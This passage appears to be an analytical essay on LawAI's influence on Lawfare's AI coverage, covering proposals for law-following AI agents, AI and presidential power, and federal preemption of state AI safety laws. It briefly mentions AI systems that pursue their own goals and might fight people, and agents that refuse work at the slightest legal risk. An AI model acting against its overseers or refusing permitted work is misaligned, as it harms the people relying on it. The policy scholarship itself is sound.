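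Now suppose the official replies that the president's lawyers have approved the search. Presidents have some authority to interpret the law for the executive branch. If the agent must accept their interpretation, a president who wants to do something illegal can get around the safeguard with a memo from a lawyer who calls it legal, and presidents can often find such a lawyer. If the agent doesn't have to accept it, a private company's software can override an elected president's interpretation of the law. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan think there are good arguments that Congress could constitutionally require law-following agents, but they list the question as unresolved.

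### Duties without personhood

The law imposes duties on persons, a category that includes companies but not AI agents. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan admit that telling an AI agent to follow the law is currently a bit like telling a cow to do so. They propose making agents "legal actors," which would have legal duties but not necessarily rights. The law would treat an agent's actions as the agent's own, so courts could judge whether they violated the agent's duties. Unlike a cow, an agent can read a statute and work out whether an action would violate it.

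Rights and duties do not always go together. Young children, for example, have many rights and few duties. The authors acknowledge that the main historical example of duties without rights is slavery, which they reject as a model. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) looked for better parallels and identified one in Spanish law. She also examined whether aligning an agent with the law is technically feasible.

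Many crimes require intent or knowledge, and people disagree about whether an AI system can have either. The authors suggest that courts could infer an agent's intent from its instructions, behavior and written reasoning. Alternatively, the law could ignore intent and consider only what the agent did. An agent that never makes false statements to obtain someone's property complies with the law against doing so, regardless of its mental state.

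Under this second approach, Congress may not need the new legal category, because it could forbid agencies to use agents that do things that would be illegal for a human official. Rhode Island's liability bill also compared AI conduct with human conduct, and it placed the liability on developers. Making agents legal actors would give lawyers a clearer way to describe what an agent did wrong, but it would not help the prisoner who lost his sight, because an agent without property can't pay damages. For such cases, the authors separately suggest that Congress let victims sue the federal government.

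Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose a very different kind of law for AI systems in *AI Risk and the Law of AGI* (2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means systems that can do most of what humans can. Salib and Goldstein would give such systems some basic rights, such as the right to own property and make contracts, so that they would have more to gain from cooperating with people than from fighting them. Their proposal deals with AI systems that pursue their own goals, whereas O'Keefe and his co-authors worry mostly about agents that are too loyal to their users. The two proposals are compatible, since O'Keefe and his co-authors leave open whether AI systems should ever have rights.

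### Vague, contested and unjust laws

Many earlier scholars assumed programmers would have to translate each law into code, which is very hard with a word like "reasonable." Language models can read laws as written. The authors expect future agents to find the relevant cases, keep up with changes and consult human lawyers when the answer is unclear.

Deciding whose interpretation of the law an agent should follow is harder. In Frazier, DiResta and colleagues (2025), *Cullen O'Keefe on the Impending Wave of AI Agents*, Renée DiResta asked what would happen when a court suspends a policy for two weeks and then allows it again. O'Keefe suggested that an agent could consult a hundred AI lawyers, each trained on the opinions of a different judge, and combine their answers in under a minute.

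This would have the agent predict what a court would decide, an approach to law that goes back to the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes. But many of the executive branch's duties never come before a court. The agent would also have to ignore the chance that an official could escape punishment by bribing a juror or getting a pardon, since neither would make the action legal. O'Keefe added that the correct answers developers would need to train an agent would be hard to produce.

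The authors don't expect AI agents to obey every law perfectly. An agent that refused whenever there was a small chance of illegality would be useless to most government agencies, while one that accepted a lot of legal risk would provide little protection. The authors leave the acceptable level of risk and the list of laws for later research.

Unjust laws pose a different problem, since an agent may understand them perfectly well. The authors acknowledge that the law permits many immoral acts and sometimes requires them. They still prefer the law to values chosen by AI companies, because elected legislatures make it and courts settle disagreements about it. As a warning, they cite Google's Gemini, which produced pictures of racially diverse German soldiers from 1943 after Google tried to make its images more diverse.

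This is a good argument against letting a few companies decide what is right for everyone, but it is much weaker when the government is the problem. Human officials sometimes resist a cruel but lawful order by resigning or delaying. An agent that only follows the law would carry it out. The authors say that law need not be the only constraint and that agents may do some moral reasoning. But someone would then have to choose the agents' morals, and the authors turned to the law partly to avoid that choice.

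More than forty scholars from law, computer science and related fields discussed law-following AI at a workshop in August 2025. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) summarized the discussions in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*. They did not try to state a consensus, and warned that individual contributors might disagree with many of the ideas. The contributors included Frazier, Salib and Anat Lior, who had earlier proposed treating the people behind an AI agent much like employers, who can be liable for what their employees do. LawAI credits the Lawfare Institute as the original publisher of the proceedings, so Lawfare contributed more to developing the idea than one article and an interview.

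### When the president no longer needs people

A president who wants to seize power needs soldiers, police and civil servants to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. O'Keefe and his co-authors worry that loyal AI agents would remove this protection. Alan Rozenshtein made a broader version of the argument in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, a lecture at the University of Toledo in October 2025. Lawfare published the text, and LawAI reprinted it with an acknowledgment.

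Rozenshtein argued that the "real constraint on presidential power has always been practical, not constitutional," in a passage that DiNapoli (2026) quotes. He described five ways in which AI could loosen it. The announcement for the Law and Technology Workshop (2025), an online seminar at which he also presented the idea, included these four:

- Presidents may gain broad emergency powers to deal with crises that AI causes.
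- The government could enforce laws automatically and almost perfectly.
- The president could dominate public debate with AI propaganda.
- Oversight of national security could become weaker.

The fifth, in DiNapoli's account, is that the president could control the whole executive branch in practice, as supporters of the "unitary executive" theory believe the Constitution provides.

Law-following agents would help most with this fifth danger, because they would refuse a president's illegal orders. They would do much less about emergency powers, which Congress could grant by statute, or automatic enforcement, since enforcing a valid law against everyone who breaks it is usually legal. A perfectly law-abiding agent could therefore help a president become much more powerful. O'Keefe's 2026 proposal to require congressional approval for the riskiest government uses of AI would do more to address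 these two dangers, since Congress could reject a use that is legal but dangerous. It would work only if Congress were willing to oppose the president.

The lecture drew responses on Lawfare and elsewhere. In January 2026, Jason DiNapoli wrote on Lawfare about the fifth mechanism, considering how an AI system centered on the Oval Office could change presidential decisions and records. Goldsmith, one of Lawfare's founders, invited Rozenshtein to his seminar and interviewed him for the newsletter *Executive Functions*.

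In a May 2026 Lawfare article, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter predicted that AI would "come for the federal workforce" under this administration or a future one. A year earlier, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan had ended their Lawfare article with a list of open questions. The 2026 article was still subtitled "An Emerging Research Agenda."

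## State AI laws, and how far LawAI's authors set Lawfare's agenda

Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, is a better test of LawAI's influence on Lawfare than law-following AI. LawAI's researchers developed law-following AI and naturally brought it to Lawfare's readers. But Congress was already fighting over preemption when LawAI's staff wrote about it in Lawfare, and people with LawAI ties took opposing sides.

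### The 2025 moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states and cities from enforcing almost any law on AI for ten years, without setting federal rules to replace those laws. Supporters later renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause," cut it to five years and tied it to new federal broadband money. They also exempted "generally applicable" laws, which treat AI like any other technology. The Senate still voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium, as LawAI's Charlie Bullock recounts in *AI Federalism* (2025).

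Republicans tried again on November 20, this time through the annual defense bill, but Congress again decided against it. President Trump then issued an executive order on preemption.

### The case for preemption

Lawfare published an argument for preemption, *1,000 AI Bills* (2025), on May 9, before the House vote. Kevin Frazier, a Lawfare editor who was also a LawAI affiliate, wrote it with Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. They counted about a thousand AI bills introduced in just over four months, most of them in the states.

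Frazier and Thierer approved of some of these, such as bills to study how state governments use AI. They objected mainly to safety rules for frontier models and to laws against algorithmic discrimination. New York's proposed RAISE Act, for example, would have required each large developer to undergo an outside inspection every year. If several states passed similar laws, a developer might need different auditors in each state, all measuring different things. Large companies could cope with this more easily than startups. Frazier and Thierer also thought that a patchwork of state rules would slow American companies in competition with China.

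The number of bills is weak evidence of a burden, since most bills never become law. The auditing example is better, because even a few conflicting laws could cause trouble.

Frazier and Thierer offered Congress two remedies. It could write a national standard that displaces conflicting state rules, as Dean Ball and Alan Rozenshtein had proposed on Lawfare in 2024, or it could pause new state rules for a "learning period," an idea from a 2024 R Street report. Congress had previously paused some state taxes on internet access and some federal rules for human spaceflight. Frazier and Thierer would have allowed a few exceptions, such as states' decisions about their own use of AI in policing and schools. They said federal safety rules could come later and called the details "secondary" to removing state power.

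Eight state legislators and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, replied in a letter on the New York Senate's website. Gonzalez, Hester and colleagues, in *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off at the Knees*, made three objections:

- American and Chinese companies build similar models with similar methods, so neither country will gain a lasting lead, and modest regulation won't change that.
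- The real choice is between state laws and almost no law, since Congress is unlikely to pass a strong national standard.
- Frazier and Thierer ignored the rights of states, which the Tenth Amendment protects.

The second objection is the strongest, because the moratorium would have blocked laws on election deepfakes in twenty states without replacing them. The first depends on a prediction about China that may be wrong, though the legislators fairly pointed out that Frazier and Thierer never estimated what state regulation would cost. The third is overstated, since Frazier and Thierer did discuss which decisions states should keep, and Congress has broad power to override state law when it regulates interstate commerce.

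### Preempting a little at a time

Lawfare published Bullock's article on November 24, four days after the second attempt began. He agreed with Frazier and Thierer that the federal government would ideally take the lead on frontier AI, because its development is largely a matter of interstate commerce. But he thought Congress should decide how to regulate something before it stops states from regulating it.

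His argument was mostly historical. Towns were the first to regulate electric power, and states began taking over in 1907. Congress began regulating interstate sales in 1935, after courts had struck down state rules on them. States and cities still license electricians and decide how deep to bury power lines. If Congress had banned state regulation in the early days of electricity, federal officials would have had to do all of this.

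The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 shows how narrow preemption can be even when Congress wants less regulation. Congress, which by then had decades of experience with air travel, stopped states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services" but left in place state rules on subjects such as airport zoning and lost luggage.

Bullock wanted preemption to match the new federal rules. If Congress required frontier developers to publish safety information and protected their whistleblowers, it could displace state laws on those two subjects but leave state rules for self-driving cars in place. Congress could also regulate less if it specifically decided that neither level of government should act. He thought any preemption should be short enough for Congress to learn from the results, and suggested two years.

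This would give both parties something to trade. Republicans needed seven Democratic votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, so they had a reason to offer substantive rules. If Congress displaced state laws first, it would have less reason to write its own rules.

Bullock accepted that his approach would let some bad state laws take effect, and that early mistakes in regulation can be hard to undo. A process that worked over decades for electricity also may not work for AI, which changes every few months. Electricity reached American homes in the 1880s, about fifty years before Congress passed the 1935 law, whereas Bullock thought even three years might be too long to freeze state AI law.

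### Trade secrets in state safety laws

Julius Hattingh, a LawAI summer fellow that year, made a different criticism of the state laws in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (2025), published on Lawfare in September. He examined bills in New York, California, Michigan and Illinois that would each make frontier developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks but let them redact trade secrets.

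A trade secret can be almost any confidential information that is valuable because competitors don't have it. If a developer invented an efficient safety test that rivals could copy once they knew the basic idea, it could lawfully hide the whole test, and the public couldn't judge whether the test was any good. Developers could also hide embarrassing information by calling it a trade secret, since the bills gave officials no clear way to challenge that claim.

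Hattingh proposed requiring developers to disclose a trade secret when the public needs it to understand a catastrophic risk, and to submit their redactions to the state attorney general, who could contest them. The second requirement matters because, under the first alone, developers would still decide for themselves what the public needed to know.

He wanted states to act early because the Constitution protects trade secrets as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the Supreme Court protected pesticide data that a company had given the government under a promise of secrecy, but not data submitted after the promise ended. An appeals court later protected tobacco companies' ingredient lists even without an explicit promise, because the law had traditionally let them keep the lists secret. If states defer to AI companies now, the companies may later be able to argue that they had come to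 rely on secrecy.

In January 2026, LawAI itself published Hattingh's follow-up, *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*. It describes xAI's court challenge to a California law that requires AI developers to disclose information about their training data.

### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026) reported that the two wanted comments before introducing a bill. The draft was close to the trade Bullock had described, substantive federal rules in exchange for preemption. Bullock analyzed the draft in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), which Lawfare published and LawAI reprinted in July.

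The draft would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal AI office, $100 million a year and make it a separate regulator. Frontier developers would have to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights. Independent auditors would regularly check whether each company's precautions were adequate and whether it followed its own plan.

California, New York and Illinois already had similar transparency laws, and Illinois also required audits. Bullock thought the federal version would work better because the draft gave federal officials broad power to write detailed rules. Under the Illinois law, a developer hires and pays its own auditor, so auditors may compete to be the least demanding. Federal officials could license auditors, revoke their licenses and set rules on conflicts of interest.

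They could also set a minimum quality for safety plans. Bullock's example was xAI, which complies with California's law by publishing a short, general plan that reveals much less than its competitors' plans do.

He found several weaknesses in these provisions. The draft would protect whistleblowers who report illegal conduct but not those who report a serious danger that breaks no law. It left unclear what would happen if an auditor found a company's precautions inadequate. The provisions also depended on the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, had generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns. Bullock still thought it worth creating the legal powers now, in case later events made officials more willing to use them.

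The preemption clause was a bigger problem for him. For three years, it would displace state laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model." The draft defined development to include training, fine-tuning and safety decisions made before release, and it exempted "post-deployment activities."

Bullock expected courts to look at what a state law does in practice. *National Meat Association v. Harris* concerned a California ban on selling meat from certain pigs. Federal law stopped states from regulating slaughterhouses, and the Supreme Court held that the sales ban worked as an order to slaughterhouses, so federal law displaced it. Similarly, if a state required chatbot operators to protect children, and they could comply only by retraining the model, a court might treat the law as a regulation of development.

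On this reading, the clause would apply well beyond catastrophic risk. Bullock thought it would almost certainly displace Texas's ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material and Colorado's rules on automated decisions. It might also displace child safety laws for chatbots in Idaho and other states, though the draft contained no child safety rules to replace them.

He worried most about losing the laws that states would otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029, as AI became more capable and its risks harder to deny. He called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but "net-negative" as written because it would block those laws. He would support a version that displaced only state laws on the subjects the new federal rules covered.

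His reading of the clause is persuasive, but his overall verdict is harder to assess. He warned that the draft could lock in a weak framework "indefinitely," but the preemption would expire after three years, so this would happen only if Congress renewed the clause without improving the federal rules. The verdict also depends on how good future state laws would be and how well the Commerce Department would do its job, and he estimated neither.

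Other critics objected to the federal rules themselves. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. House Democrats' AI commission made a similar complaint. Bullock answered that nobody had introduced a more ambitious framework.

On July 23, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, a shorter bill drawn from the draft, with Trahan among its cosponsors. It would require audits, incident reports and safety plans, with heavier duties for larger developers. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the sponsors said it would set uniform national standards on these subjects and avoid a patchwork of state rules. The bill sounds closer to the trade Bullock wanted, but he would judge it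 by the wording of any preemption clause.

Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by September 17. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends in January 2027 will have to start again.

### Radical optionality

Five days after Obernolte and Trahan released their draft, Rozenshtein interviewed Bullock and LawAI's director, Christoph Winter, on Lawfare's podcast *Scaling Laws*. They discussed the pair's paper on "radical optionality," the broader theory behind Bullock's position. Bullock and Winter argued that AI might transform society within a decade, but that nobody knows enough about its abilities or risks to write lasting rules now. They said that leaving everything to the market would be dangerous if AI threatened national security, and that European-style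 rules risk demanding more expertise than regulators yet have.

Winter and Bullock wanted governments to spend heavily on their ability to regulate. They proposed that the United States hire technical experts for a well-funded agency like Britain's AI Security Institute, which would test models and set standards. Companies selling AI to the government would have to meet cybersecurity requirements, and democracies would set up ways to share information before a crisis. Broad preemption would undermine this strategy by removing the states' options before the federal government had developed its own.

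The episode was a conversation among LawAI colleagues. Its summary, in *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality* (2026), identified Rozenshtein as a visiting senior fellow at LawAI, which some of his Lawfare articles had not done. The summary did not mention his job at Anthropic, perhaps because they recorded the interview before he moved there.

### Counting articles and guests

LawAI's record for 2025 includes about five Lawfare items: Bullock's and Hattingh's articles, Rozenshtein's lecture on presidential power, and an article and a podcast on law-following AI. Lawfare published more than 1,000 items that year, so LawAI's share was about half a percent.

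That figure may understate LawAI's importance. Most of Lawfare's output concerned subjects such as deportations and the war in Ukraine, on which LawAI has no expertise. LawAI's share of Lawfare's AI items would be more informative. If Lawfare published 100 such items, for example, LawAI's share would be 5 percent. But Lawfare's executive editor, Natalie Orpett, did not break down the total by subject.

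Looking only at articles about state AI laws has the opposite problem. Of five such articles, at least four had an author with LawAI ties. Bullock, who wrote two, was on LawAI's staff, Hattingh had just been a fellow, and Frazier, who wrote his with Thierer, was an affiliate. Ball and Rozenshtein wrote the fifth. The five are not a random sample, since LawAI itself promoted three of them.

The podcast, *Scaling Laws*, provides a larger sample. The table covers 69 episodes. It uses Lawfare's episode titles for the first two periods and fuller descriptions for the third.

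| Period | Episodes | With LawAI staff as guests | With guests from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google | With Dean Ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to autumn 2025 | 30 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Early to summer 2026 | 30 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Autumn 2026 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These are minimum figures, because some titles name no guests or leave out their employers. Even so, Ball, who has proposed federal transparency rules in exchange for preempting several kinds of state law, appeared by name more often than all of LawAI's staff combined. LawAI's stronger connection was through the program's hosts. Frazier hosted all nine of the autumn 2026 episodes.

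### What explains the overlap?

LawAI's authors may have introduced themes that Lawfare then took up. There is some evidence for this in Lawfare's review of 2025, where Frazier's entry on state AI laws mentioned that Lawfare had covered state proposals' failure to deal adequately with trade secrets. He probably meant Hattingh's article, but he did not name Hattingh, and Lawfare has published another article on trade secrets and the Constitution. Frazier listed this failure among the "legal shortcomings" of state proposals, whereas Hattingh had wanted to make those proposals stronger. Bullock's influence is easier to trace in a *Scaling Laws* episode about Trump's executive order, because its notes cite his legal analysis.

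But LawAI's staff did not introduce preemption to Lawfare. Ball and Rozenshtein wrote about it in 2024, and Frazier interviewed Thierer on *Lawfare Daily* in April 2025, more than seven months before Bullock's article. LawAI's affiliates also wrote on both sides of the argument, so crediting LawAI with all their work would credit it with both positions. The two AI entries in the 2025 review don't mention law-following AI or tort liability for AI developers, the subjects of LawAI authors' most distinctive proposals.

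Lawfare may simply have been an open forum. It published Frazier and Thierer as well as Bullock, and in his entry in the review, Frazier mentions articles that defended state regulation, contrary to his own position. Guests on *Scaling Laws* have included Ball and Scott Wiener, the California senator behind the state's frontier AI law. But someone still had to choose the articles and guests, and the editors who specialized in AI had LawAI ties. Orpett wrote that she had asked colleagues to reflect on their own areas for the review, but she did not explain how Lawfare chooses AI topics during the year.

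Events explain the timing better than either of these explanations. The first episode of *Scaling Laws* was about the moratorium's defeat. The executive order and the Great American AI Act each prompted coverage within weeks. Jakub Kraus, Lawfare's Tarbell fellow, devoted almost all of his AI entry in the review to the Trump administration's actions, including its AI Action Plan and chip export decisions.

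Kraus came to Lawfare from the Center for AI Policy and later became an associate editor at the Center for AI Safety, according to Lawfare's *Jakub Kraus*. With a reporter assigned to AI, Lawfare would probably have covered the preemption fight without LawAI's help.

Events don't explain why Lawfare turned to Bullock, though. His long historical article appeared four days after Republicans revived preemption, so he had probably worked out much of the argument beforehand. LawAI pays specialists to study these questions full-time, which gives it an advantage when editors need an article quickly.
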